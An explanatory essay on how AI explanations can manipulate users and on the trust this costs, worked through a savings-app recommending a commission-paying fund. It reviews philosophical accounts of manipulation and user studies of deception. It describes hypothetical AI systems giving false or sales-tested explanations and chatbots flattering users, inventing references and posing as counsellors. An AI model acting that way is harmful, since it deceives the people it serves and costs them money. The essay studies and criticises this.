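# Manipulation through AI explanations: the expected loss of trust and the safeguards needed

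## What counts as manipulation by an explanation?

Manipulation by an explanation happens when someone uses the stated reason for an AI system's output to steer a person instead of informing them. The output can be a credit decision, a diagnosis or advice. An explanation is whatever the system or its provider offers as the reason for that output, such as a chart of factors, a rule, an example or a written paragraph. The explanation provider is whoever controls which explanation the user sees. This is usually the developer or the company that deploys the system, but occasionally it is an intruder.

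Demand for explanations grew because many of the best-performing models are too complex for people to follow. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) lists five purposes of explanations: winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions, catching faulty reasoning, improving the model, and helping people learn over time. An explanation has to be accurate to catch faulty reasoning, but it only has to be convincing to win acceptance.

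### What an AI explanation can be

Suppose a savings app has an assistant that recommends investment funds, and the app's owner earns a commission on some of them. A customer with 10,000 euros to invest for ten years asks which fund to buy. The assistant's ranking program scores each fund, and Fund A scores highest.

| Points for | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the customer's risk level | 30 | 30 |
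| Five-year return | 22 | 30 |
| Commission to the app's owner | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 60 |

Fund A charges 1.5 percent a year and Fund B 0.2 percent. If both grow by 5 percent a year before charges, the customer ends up with about 14,100 euros in Fund A or about 16,000 in Fund B.

The assistant could explain its recommendation with a list of weighted factors, here 30, 22 and 20. For models more complex than a sum of points, developers use methods such as SHAP, which credits each input with its average contribution to the output across all the orders in which the inputs could be added. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, such as "If Fund A had paid no commission, Fund B would have come first." An explanation by example presents similar cases, such as earlier customers with the same risk level and what they bought. A language model can also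 write an explanation in prose. Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns one output and global if it concerns the system's overall behaviour.

Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method or step produces them after the output. Martens and colleagues note the irony that developers respond to the opacity of one complex system by adding another.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader. It can be one without the other, because faithfulness depends on a computation the reader usually cannot see, while plausibility depends on what the reader already believes. In one of the credit-scoring examples from Martens and colleagues, an explanation cites stable employment when the model never used it. Most applicants would believe that explanation, because employment ought to matter for a loan.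 A language model's explanations can have the same problem. Developers train the model to write text that people find sensible, but that training does not by itself make the text reflect the calculation that put Fund A first.

There is usually more than one faithful explanation of a recommendation. If the assistant lists the points that make up Fund A's total, risk level contributes the most. If it lists the differences between Fund A and Fund B, which are 0, minus 8 and plus 20, only the commission favours Fund A. Both lists are correct. Martens and colleagues warn that a provider can exploit this choice to manipulate people while still claiming technical correctness. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would have brought approval, but withholds the fact that being male instead of female would have too. The example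 is hypothetical, and they ask for studies of how often this happens in practice.

### Four explanations for one fund

The app's owner could show the customer any of these texts:

- Faithful: "Fund A came first because we earn a commission on it. Without the commission, Fund B would have come first."
- Incomplete: "Fund A scored well on your risk level and its five-year return." A designer capped the list at two factors to keep it readable, and the commission came third.
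- False: "Fund A came first because it has the lowest charges."
- True but chosen to steer: "Fund A fits your risk level, and seven in ten customers like you chose it." The owner tried out twenty true texts and kept the one that sold the most.

The incomplete, false and steering texts are all misleading explanations, meaning that they lead the reader to a false belief about the output or the system, whether or not anyone intended it. In each case the customer comes away thinking that Fund A won on merit. This can happen by accident, as the incomplete text shows. Both of the factors it mentions did add to Fund A's score, but neither helped it beat Fund B.

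### Three accounts of manipulation

Informing people means giving them true and relevant facts. Persuading them, in the narrow sense philosophers use, means offering reasons they can weigh for themselves. Deceiving them means causing them to believe something false. Manipulation overlaps with deception but can also work through true statements. Theorists usually contrast it with both rational persuasion and coercion, which removes a person's acceptable alternatives, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes several rival families of accounts and a minority of theorists who think no general definition is possible.

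Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is deliberately hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits the experience of people who discover afterwards that somebody was steering them. It also distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which is normally open.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that some manipulation is fully visible. A father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. A marketing expert knows why baby products keep appearing on her screen as she nears thirty, and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the buyer sees through it. Whether an act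 is manipulation would then depend on how alert the victim is, which would encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden reply that someone who can see the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration, so giving in to it is still their own decision.

A second approach identifies manipulation by the fault it introduces in the person influenced. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) holds that beliefs should be true, desires should follow what one has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, for example by lying to create a false belief or by provoking exaggerated fear.

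On Klenk's own proposal, a person acts manipulatively if they want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose their method without regard to whether it will reveal any reasons the other person has for doing so. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but later changed the term to "indifference". *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "carelessness" wrongly suggested lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care. The manipulator need not wish anyone harm and may even want to help.

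Applied to the fund, the accounts agree on less than one might expect.

| Explanation | Hidden influence | Faulty influence | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | No | No | No, if the owner chose the wording to inform |
| Incomplete | No, because nobody meant to hide the commission | No, because nobody meant to mislead | No, if the two-factor cap was an attempt at clarity |
| False | Yes, if the owner knows it is false and the customer does not | Yes, if the owner knows it is false | Yes, unless it is an honest mistake |
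| True but chosen to steer | Yes, while the customer is unaware of the steering | Yes, if the owner wants the customer to draw a false conclusion | Yes |

The steering text is a somewhat difficult case for Noggle's account because each statement in it is true. On that account, the text is manipulative only if the fault lies in the conclusion the customer draws or in the weight they give to the seven in ten. Those customers may well have bought Fund A because the assistant recommended it to them too. A different problem for the hidden-influence account is that a customer who read a small-print disclosure of the commission and the sales testing, and bought Fund A anyway, would no longer count as manipulated. Klenk's verdict would stay the same because the disclosure does not change the owner's grounds for choosing the text.

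The incomplete text and the steering text could also be identical. If the owner's tests had shown that the two-factor text sold best, and the owner kept it for that reason, the same sentence would be manipulative. An investigator could not tell this from the text alone and would need the test records or the owner's instructions to the designers.

Klenk's account also covers more than many people would want, because even accurate disclosure can count as manipulation. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) discusses the FICO score, which over 90 percent of American lenders use to judge creditworthiness. Lenders benefit when borrowers learn how the score works and adapt to it, and Wang had argued in an earlier paper that this openness exploits people's weaknesses. Klenk rejects that argument on the grounds that any unfairness lies in the scoring system, not in the openness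 about it. But openness can still be manipulative if a company chooses its method of explanation for the wrong reason. For example, a firm that explains its algorithm by video is informing customers if it chose video because it helps them understand, but manipulating them if it chose video because it makes them like the firm.

Klenk also applies the term "manipulative" to companies that publish information only to satisfy a regulator, or because their software library happened to include the feature. The category therefore covers both thoughtless defaults and swindles. Klenk can group them together because "manipulative", in this usage, describes how an influence came about and leaves open whether it was wrong. But most people use the word as an accusation, and they will find the category too wide.

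### When nobody intended anything

Now suppose the owner lets a language model write the explanations and trains it only on whether the customer buys. After some weeks, the model mostly produces the line about seven in ten customers. Nobody at the company chose or read this line, and we assume the model has no intentions.

The hidden-influence account requires deliberate hiding and Noggle's requires an intention to make someone fall short, so the model is not a manipulator under either. Their supporters can call the owner the manipulator, because the owner set the training goal. That works well if the owner foresaw the result. Otherwise, both accounts imply that the customer was not manipulated, even though something steered the customer in just the way they describe.

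The indifference account works better here, although a machine cannot literally disregard anything. To apply it, we have to explain why this text appeared and not another. The text appeared because it sold funds, and it would have appeared whether or not it showed the customer a reason to buy. Klenk likewise argues that somebody is using a recommender system manipulatively if the system shows content because it holds attention and not because it reveals reasons. Klenk leaves open whether the system itself can be the manipulator or only a manipulator's tool.

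The most workable definition for AI stays close to Klenk's. A manipulative explanation is one shaped to steer the reader toward the provider's or the system's goal by means other than informing them. The shaping can come from a copywriter or from a training process. An explanation can be manipulative even if it contains no lie and the reader notices the steering.

### Dark patterns and pitfalls

Designers have their own vocabulary for some of this. A dark pattern is a user interface that someone has built to trick people for another party's benefit. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, took five known families of dark patterns and worked out what each would look like in an explanation:

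- Nagging interrupts or diverts the user, as when a click on "Why was this recommended to me?" opens the explanation and an advertiser's page together.
- Obstruction makes an explanation hard to find or hard to read. The provider can bury it in technical language, or write "based on factors such as" and leave out the sensitive ones.
- Sneaking slips in something else, for instance further advertisements presented as the reason for the first.
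- Interface interference favours the option that suits the provider. An automated investment adviser might preselect "hide explanations" and describe this as tidying the screen.
- Forced action sets a price on the explanation. A shop might reveal why it recommended a product only after the customer has placed the order.

The savings app could use nearly all of them. Several manipulate users through where or when the explanation appears, without any false or selective statement. Chromik and colleagues offered these as possibilities to provoke discussion and did not survey products to see which ones companies use.

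Explanations designed in good faith can also cause harm. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, call these unintended effects pitfalls and illustrate them with an earlier experiment. Participants imagined themselves trapped on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots took identical actions and differed only in how they accounted for them. One gave reasons in plain language, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. These were Q-values, which rank the available actions by expected usefulness but do not show why one action is better than another.

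The researchers had included the numbers as a baseline and did not expect them to impress anybody, but they impressed participants with and without a background in AI. Those with the background associated mathematics with logical thinking, rated the robot intelligent although they found it the hardest to understand, and thought they could use the numbers later. Those without it took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. The study measured what people thought after watching videos, and nobody had to act on a robot's advice, so it is better evidence of misplaced confidence than of bad decisions.

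Intention separates a dark pattern from a pitfall, but a pitfall can become a dark pattern over time. Ehsan and Riedl point out that anyone who knows about a pitfall can exploit it deliberately, for instance by filling an explanation with invented figures. They also trace some dark patterns to perverse incentives, such as a company's drive for growth above all else. A firm might add numbers to its explanations in good faith, later learn that they inflate confidence, and keep them because sales went up. On the indifference account, the firm began to manipulate its customers when higher sales became its reason for keeping the numbers, even though the explanations looked the same as before.

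### Nudging toward a good choice

Suppose the company that owns the savings app has better motives. It drops the commission, the assistant recommends the cheap Fund B, and the company wants customers to accept. It might use the assistant's explanation as a nudge, which is a way of presenting a choice that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or changing the financial incentives much. Would that be manipulative?

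Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sorts explanations by whether they nudge people or "boost" them by building a skill they keep. Franklin places local lists of factors, and explanations built from familiar concepts, closer to nudges because they supply a little relevant information at the moment of decision. Global explanations and counterfactuals are closer to boosts because they can teach people what matters in a field or when the system is likely to err. This is a proposal, not a finding, but Franklin describes how to test it. Doctors would look for pneumonia in X-rays with no AI, with an AI, or with an AI and one of two kinds of explanation, then repeat the task two weeks later without help. If those who had used explanations still performed as well as before, they would have learned something from the explanations.

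The distinction helps us judge what an explanation leaves people with, but it does not settle whether the explanation manipulates them. A local explanation can state exactly the fact that matters, and a counterfactual can be selective, as when the bank omits gender.

An explanation can be manipulative even when it leads to a good outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a surgeon who knows that patients more often accept an operation when it is described as having a 90 percent survival rate than when it is described as having a 10 percent fatality rate, and who picks the wording accordingly. Some defenders of nudging say that the surgeon has to choose one wording or the other, so the choice cannot be manipulative. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded train, where everyone bumps into someone but a passenger is still not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the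 door. For Klenk, such benevolent steering is manipulative when the means serve only to get the result, though it may still be permissible, as it often is between parents and small children.

The company is therefore not manipulating the customer when it says that Fund B's lower charges could leave them about 1,900 euros better off after ten years, provided it chose that figure because it shows the customer why Fund B is better. This holds even if the company hopes the figure will persuade them. If the company instead says that most similar customers choose Fund B, and says so because that line tested well, it is manipulating the customer on Klenk's account, even though the advice is sound. Noggle's account is more lenient, as long as the line is true and the customer gives it no more weight than it deserves.

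### Trust, reliance and the feeling of being manipulated

Trust in a system is the willingness to depend on it because one believes it is capable, well-intentioned and honest. Reliance is acting on its output. A customer in a hurry may buy Fund A on an app's advice without trusting the app, while another may trust it completely but never buy. Overreliance means following an output that is wrong. Counting how often people follow advice measures reliance, while a questionnaire about honesty measures something closer to trust.

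A trust violation is an event that breaks a trusting expectation. If the app ranked Fund A first because it used last year's prices, it failed in ability. If it ranked Fund A first for the commission but told the customer that the ranking was based on merit, the owner failed in honesty and goodwill, though the customer may lose the same 1,900 euros in either case.

Perceived manipulation is the user's belief that they are being manipulated. Users can believe this wrongly, or fail to notice real manipulation. The belief can arise even when nobody intended to manipulate them, because people react to interactive machines as if the machines had intentions. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, describe shoppers who felt that a self-checkout till was shaming them in public. The shoppers knew that neither the machine nor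 its designer necessarily meant to offend them, but they still described the experience as rude. Similarly, a customer who reads the faithful text about the commission may well feel manipulated by the app, even though it has just given them the one fact that the other three texts left out.

The opposite error, failing to notice manipulation, is harder to study. On the hidden-influence account, people cannot be aware of manipulation while it is happening. On Klenk's account they can be, but a provider who tests explanations for sales has an incentive to keep the ones that arouse no suspicion. A customer who reads the line about seven in ten, feels well informed and buys Fund A would have nothing to report to a researcher who asked about manipulation.

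## What do users say about being manipulated by AI?

Nobody seems to have asked users directly how they would react on learning that an AI explanation had manipulated them. Researchers often assume that they would stop trusting the system. *Trust in AI* (2024), a literature review, lists surveillance and manipulation among the main sources of distrust. The nearest evidence comes from studies that asked people what they want from an explanation, when it is acceptable for a robot to lie, or which chatbot answers feel deceptive.

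### Interviews about explanations

The closest thing to a direct complaint about manipulation comes from focus groups on recommendations. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2023) held five online discussions for *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* with 30 people aged 19 to 35, most of them students. Participants looked at mock-ups of a shop, a housing site and a film service, and a facilitator asked what information they wanted to see with each recommendation. They said they treated customer reviews as part of the explanation, but most of them worried about fake reviews, and one said, "I am not sure if the AI is manipulating the reviews."

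These participants wanted the system to filter out fake reviews, and some suggested rewarding customers for writing detailed reviews. They said they would probably stop using a system if an explanation contained too much unnecessary information. The discussions therefore show that some people fear manipulation through explanations, but not that this fear would make them stop using a system.

The fear of manipulation did not come up in a smaller study, *Trust in Transparency* (Sunny, 2025). Sunny interviewed seven people, recruited through friends and neighbours, who had tried a simulated loan system. Sunny asked about the accuracy, length and consistency of the system's explanations, then whether anything else had affected their trust. The reported answers are about unclear confidence scores, long texts and missing context. One participant objected that an explanation "didn't reflect what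 the system actually did", which is a complaint about faithfulness. Sunny classed it as incorrect content, which may be all the participant meant. But Sunny did not ask about motives, so it is unclear whether the participant suspected a mistake or a trick.

Suspicion could also show up indirectly, when explanations fail to raise trust. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and users' trust in it. This means differences in explainability account for only about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

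In a separate article, Atf and Lewis suggest four reasons why explanations sometimes fail to raise trust: users may already hold opposing views, find the explanations too technical, suspect them of being manipulative, or distrust anything an AI system tells them. They cite a study in which some users suspected manipulation after seeing extra visual explanations in an app, and rated the app lower as a result. They collected no data on how common this suspicion is compared with the other three reasons. The users may also have been wrong to suspect manipulation.

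A project in Vienna suggests the provider's motives matter to users. Atf and Lewis describe how residents helped build a tool that showed them their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference to them. They trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it rather than a company seeking profit. If customers of the savings app think the same way, even a faithful explanation may do little to win over those who distrust the owner.

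### Which lies people excuse

Researchers who study robots have asked more directly about dishonesty. In one scenario, a rescuer in an earthquake-damaged building takes a long detour because rubble blocks several passages. A teammate who has only the original floor plan asks why. A full answer would list every blockage, so the rescuer instead says that a particular door is blocked, which is false but would explain the route.

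Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, put this case to 147 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some imagined telling the lie to a human teammate, some imagined telling it to a robot, and the rest judged a robot that told it to a human. Participants were fairly receptive to the lie, and about 60 percent of those who imagined lying to a robot approved. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out from a replay of the mission, approval still prevailed only among those who imagined lying to a robot.

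The chance of discovery does not make the lie more dishonest. Participants may have approved at first partly because they expected nobody to notice, or they may have thought discovery would hurt the teammate or the team. Nobody asked them how they would feel about being deceived themselves.

The same participants also judged an explanation that was true of the building but unfaithful, meaning that the teammate had not used it to plan the route. Only 15 percent of those with a human teammate objected, and support was about ten points higher when the teammate was a robot. People may therefore tolerate an unfaithful explanation as long as it is factually true. If so, they are more lenient towards post-hoc explanations than many researchers are.

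In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of deception. They recruited 498 people online and gave each one story to read.

| What the robot did | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) | Called it unjustifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon | 62 | 23 | 10 of 169 |
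| Complained to a colleague of soreness it could not feel | 60 | −39 | 38 of 166 |
| Secretly filmed a guest while cleaning a holiday home | 78 | −75 | 58 of 161 |

Participants found the comforting lie and the pretended soreness about equally deceptive, but approval of the two differed by 62 points. Many defended the lie because it spared the woman pain. Fewer defended the soreness as a way of bonding with colleagues, or the filming as a precaution against burglars. This suggests people excuse a deception when it serves the person deceived. But the stories also differ in setting and stakes, so the purpose of the deception may not explain the whole gap.

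About 80 percent of those who read about the filming thought that someone besides the robot had acted deceptively, usually the owner or manager of the house. In the other two stories, most participants named nobody else. A savings app that conceals a commission is more like the filming than the comforting lie, because the concealment benefits the owner. Customers would therefore probably condemn it and blame the company. But Rosero and colleagues did not ask whether participants would still trust or use the robot, so we cannot tell from their results whether those customers would leave.

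### Manipulative answers from chatbots

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*. They interviewed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29, most living in the United States or China. Participants read 11 short exchanges based on real incidents, each with a manipulative answer and a neutral one side by side. The interviewer asked whether anything in either answer felt manipulative or deceptive.

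Participants were good at spotting answers that broke an obvious rule or tried to sell something. Thirty-one of the 34 objected to a chatbot that added shopping links to its advice on bedroom lighting, and 29 to one that posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 noticed needless length, 17 noticed exaggerated flattery, and 15 noticed a chatbot drawing on a paywalled article without saying so. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 comparisons, or 83 percent, but they also give an average of about 7.5 out of 11 per person, or 68 percent. The higher figure may include people who saw the problem only after the interviewer explained it.

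Participants often missed manipulation that looked like ordinary helpfulness. In one exchange, a user says they have stopped taking their medication, and the chatbot congratulates them on their spiritual growth. One woman found this reply "heart-warming" and felt deceived only after reading the neutral answer, which recommended talking to a doctor.

In the exchange most relevant to explanations, the chatbot supported its answer with academic references that appeared to be invented. Some participants noticed, including one who had often seen ChatGPT cite articles that did not match its claims. Thirteen participants blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. For the fake counsellor, 22 blamed the company and eight blamed the model. Participants may have seen the invented references as a malfunction and the false identity as a design choice. If so, a company could pass off a deliberately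 misleading explanation as a technical error, and it would benefit if people forgive errors more readily than dishonesty.

Participants who recognised manipulation still preferred the manipulative answer in 57 of the 310 cases (18 percent). Only one of 31 preferred the answer with shopping links, but eight of 25 preferred the flattering answer, and ten of 19 preferred the answer that gave them the contents of the paywalled article.

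The same person could also react in quite different ways, so it would be misleading to class some users as simply for or against manipulation. A 21-year-old woman said that the flattery would have influenced her if nobody had pointed it out, but she was happy to get the positivity and saw no need to avoid it. A 26-year-old man called flattery manipulation, "just not in a bad way", but when the chatbot gave a politically slanted answer, he said that all he could do was stop using it.

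### Public worry

Surveys of the general public find a lot of worry about manipulation, but mostly about kinds that don't involve AI explanations. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports a survey of Americans in which almost 40 percent were "extremely concerned" and another 18 percent "very concerned" that somebody could use AI-generated photos and audio to manipulate an election. Just over half were very or extremely concerned that AI-generated calls or messages could trick people into giving up personal information, while 32 percent were as concerned about robots providing healthcare.

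These questions are about fraudsters and political operatives who use AI against the public. The figures do not measure how many people expect their own assistant to manipulate them, because a person can worry about both groups and still believe whatever their assistant tells them about a fund.

### Knowing about manipulation and carrying on

People's experience with websites gives a reason to doubt that they leave when they know they are being manipulated. In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people in the United Kingdom in July 2020. The sample matched the population by age, gender and ethnic origin. Participants rated three statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), once about themselves and once about people in general.

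| Statement | Themselves | People in general |
|---|---|---|
| Online design can influence choices and behaviour | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Manipulative design can cause harm | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| I am worried about its influence | −0.29 | 0.60 |

Participants knew that design influenced them, but they worried mainly about other people. They then looked at nine manipulative screens and one harmless one, and 59% correctly identified the trick in at least five of the nine. One screen explained the benefits of face recognition and the drawbacks of turning it off, but left out the risks of turning it on. Just over half of the participants fully identified the problem. Selective explanations are meant to look like ordinary ones, and one of the other participants wrote that "it's just explaining the benefits of using face recognition".

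Participants found a confusing page for closing an account the least acceptable design, but its trick was also one of the hardest to identify, and only 16 percent fully did so. They rated autoplay, which starts the next video by itself, the most influential design, and it was the only one they found acceptable on average. People who spotted more of the tricks thought themselves slightly less likely to fall for them, but general awareness of manipulation made no difference on average. These results rest on people's own estimates of how easily they are influenced, because Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues did not observe their behavior.

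A field study with a social robot had similar results. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* reports that 21 percent of the older adults interviewed found the robot emotionally deceptive, and all of those who did had medium or high scores for attachment to it. The researchers had deliberately kept the deception mild, so this does not show that people would stay attached to a robot that seriously misled them.

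### What a stated expectation can predict

People who say they would stop trusting an app that manipulated them are describing what they would do if they found out, and many never will. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often did not consider explanations in detail, especially when the AI's suggestion matched their own view. A customer who already likes Fund A may barely read the AI's reason for recommending it. Detection was much easier in the chatbot interviews, where participants had a neutral answer for comparison and an interviewer asked about deception. Even so, participants both recognised and rejected the manipulation in only 253 of 374 comparisons, about two thirds.

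People who find out they were steered may not act on it. They may decide that the steering was harmless, as some participants did with flattery, or they may have no better app to switch to. They may also lose trust in the app but still rely on it because it is convenient, so their purchases would not reveal the loss of trust.

Hypothetical answers can also underestimate how strongly people react to manipulation. People who read about a deceptive robot have lost nothing, whereas a customer who discovers that a hidden commission cost them 1,900 euros may react more strongly than they would have predicted. Researchers can establish the size of that reaction only through experiments that reveal real manipulation to participants and then measure their trust.

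People's stated expectations seem to predict how they respond to manipulation they can see. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which aggressive dark patterns provoked a backlash, while subtle ones more than doubled the sign-up rate for a dubious service. A company that took its customers' warnings seriously might therefore make its manipulation harder to notice.

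## Why would manipulation damage trust more than a mistake?

The customer who buys Fund A ends up about 1,900 euros worse off whether the app ranked it first because of an old price list or the commission. Philosophers and psychologists have nevertheless given several reasons, some stronger than others, why the commission should damage trust in the app more. Most of these reasons come from research on how people judge one another, so they may not apply to software.

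### Betrayal and disappointment

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. We can rely on people's habits, fear or self-interest, but trusting them means relying on their good will toward us. Immanuel Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept, he might have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they had never depended on his good will.

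A customer who follows the app because its picks have done well is in the position of Kant's neighbours. A customer who believes its explanations also depends on the owner to tell the truth even when lying would earn more. The old price list would disappoint both customers, but by hiding the commission the owner would betray the one who believed the explanations.

Baier adds that we usually trust someone with something specific and leave them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if the intention was kind, because the parents entrusted the babysitter only with the child. The same could be said of the company that dropped its commission and steers customers toward the cheap Fund B. Its customers asked for a comparison of funds and kept the decision for themselves. If the company wins them over with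 a line it chose only because it sells, it has taken over a decision they never gave it, even though they end up with the better fund.

Baier's distinction explains how manipulation wrongs people in a way that an error does not, but it does not establish whether people will react more strongly to manipulation. Baier later wrote in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values that trust is "easily wounded and not at all easily healed", but this is her observation, not a measured result. Betrayed people may also behave much as before. Baier points out that after someone has deliberately poisoned food on a local shop's shelves, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, now with suspicion and anxiety. The shop's sales alone might not reveal the loss of trust. Customers who always regarded the savings app as a sales tool never trusted it in Baier's sense, so the commission cannot betray them.

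### What one lie reveals

Psychologists usually break trust down further. In a widely used 1995 model, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed that we judge others on ability, benevolence and integrity. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) pose these as questions about whether a partner is competent, has our interests in mind and holds acceptable principles. The hidden commission counts against the owner's benevolence and integrity but hardly against anyone's ability, since it takes some skill to write an explanation that persuades people to buy.

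Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, explain why people judge a failure of integrity differently from a failure of ability. People assume that a skilled person can have a bad day but that an unskilled person cannot produce an excellent result. They also assume that dishonest people often behave well, when it suits them or when someone is watching, but that honest people do not cheat. They therefore treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character but give one error little weight as evidence of incompetence.

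Some invented numbers illustrate how large the difference could be. Suppose a good adviser gets 10 percent of recommendations wrong and a poor one gets 30 percent wrong. A single error then triples the odds that the adviser is poor, meaning the chance that the adviser is poor divided by the chance that the adviser is good. Now suppose an honest adviser deceives clients in 0.1 percent of cases and a dishonest one in 10 percent. A single deception then multiplies the odds that the adviser is dishonest by 100.

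Trust also recovers more slowly after a deception than after an error. Five correct recommendations are enough to offset one error, but it takes about 44 honest dealings to offset one deception, because even the dishonest adviser is honest 90 percent of the time. The customer would also have to know that those 44 dealings were honest, which is hard for a deceived customer to judge.

Slovic described a similar imbalance in a 1993 article on public attitudes to risk. Students rated how news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers, and bad news had more effect than good news. But this applies to all bad news, including honest accidents, so it does not by itself show that manipulation is worse than a mistake. It is also hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' account, in which good news about competence outweighs bad, though the two may describe different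 kinds of task. A brilliant result proves skill because few people could achieve it, whereas another uneventful day at a power plant proves little. Ranking funds is more like running the power plant, so customers may take an error by the app more seriously than Kim and colleagues would predict.

Kim and colleagues tested their account on students who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter brought up an accusation from the applicant's last job, that she had filed a tax return understating a client's income. Some students heard that she did not know the tax rules well enough, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. In a pilot study, 71 students rated her on seven-point scales just before and just after the accusation.

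| Rating | Accused of incompetence | Accused of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.64 to 2.68 | 5.57 to 3.68 |
| Integrity | 5.32 to 3.51 | 5.11 to 2.14 |
| Willingness to take a risk on her | 3.91 to 2.43 | 3.63 to 2.15 |
| Willingness to hire her | 5.28 to 3.26 | 4.84 to 2.00 |

Each accusation lowered ratings of the quality it concerned by almost three points. Willingness to hire the applicant fell further after the accusation of dishonesty, but willingness to take a risk on her fell by 1.48 points in both groups. If one dishonest act were so much more revealing than one error, we would expect a clearer gap between the groups.

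In the main study, with 200 students, she either denied the accusation or apologised and promised that it would not happen again. The gap appeared when she apologised. Her integrity rating was then 5.32 if she had made an honest mistake and 2.73 if she had acted on purpose. The students apparently doubted that someone can learn to be honest, though they accepted that someone can learn the tax rules.

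A further study with 444 students gives less support to the idea that dishonesty damages trust more overall. These students also read an official ruling on whether the accountant was guilty. Among those who saw her apologise and then read that she was guilty, integrity ratings again differed widely, at 4.60 for the mistake and 2.63 for the deliberate act, but willingness to hire her was almost the same, at 4.21 and 4.07. The ruling may have contributed to this, because it used the word "malfeasance" in both versions, which could have made the honest mistake sound shady.

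If she had denied an honest mistake and was then ruled guilty, her integrity rating was 2.62, as low as if she had committed the fraud. A company that invents a false explanation for an ordinary software error runs the same risk.

### Errors and choices by machines

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, made a similar comparison with a machine. They asked 44 students to follow a guide, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, through two simulated military missions. On each mission an explosive went off harmlessly a few metres ahead. Afterwards the guide explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, or that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger because they were losing time.

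Ratings of the guide's benevolence recovered from 3.1 to 3.8 on a five-point scale after the explanation about the sensor, but fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7, after the explanation about the route. Integrity ratings recovered after the sensor explanation and barely moved after the route explanation. Whether the guide was a soldier or a robot made no difference.

The guide that chose the risky route was open about its priorities and put the mission before its own interests. If people still believe less in such a guide's good will, a secret commission should do at least as much damage, although the experiment did not test concealment. However, students were not significantly less willing to take the risk-taking guide on another mission, so, as with the accountant, a worse opinion of a partner's motives did not clearly change what people would do.

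Alarcon and colleagues found no extra damage to trust from bad motives. Their 44 participants played a game in which they lent up to 13 real dollars a round to a human or robot partner, who ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes and then sent some money back. In two of the five rounds, the partner ran into buildings and missed boxes, sent back less than it had promised, or mostly collected boxes that paid only itself. Participants got the same amount back in all three cases. Poor play hurt ratings of ability most, but otherwise the kind of violation made no difference to participants' ratings or to how much they lent. But with only about seven people for each combination of partner and violation, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

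Other researchers expect a real difference. Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, cite a 2018 report by Clark which concludes that machines lose more trust through failures of integrity than through failures of competence. They designed a cleaner test, in which a team loses 100 points because its robot picks up either a worthless target or one that adds the 100 points to the robot's own score. The paper presents only the plan for this experiment.

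The difference may also be smaller for machines than for people. Alarcon and colleagues describe a tendency to think of automated systems as nearly perfect, which makes people less forgiving when one fails. We excuse an accountant's mistake because we know that good accountants make mistakes, but someone who thinks software never miscalculates may take one wrong total as proof that the app is broken.

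### Harm from a safeguard

People react especially badly when something that should protect them harms them instead. Koehler and Gershoff discussed this reaction, known as betrayal aversion, in a 2003 article subtitled "When agents of protection become agents of harm". In a later paper, *Safety First?*, they report that consumers tend to choose safety products that protect them less overall to avoid a tiny chance that the product itself will hurt them.

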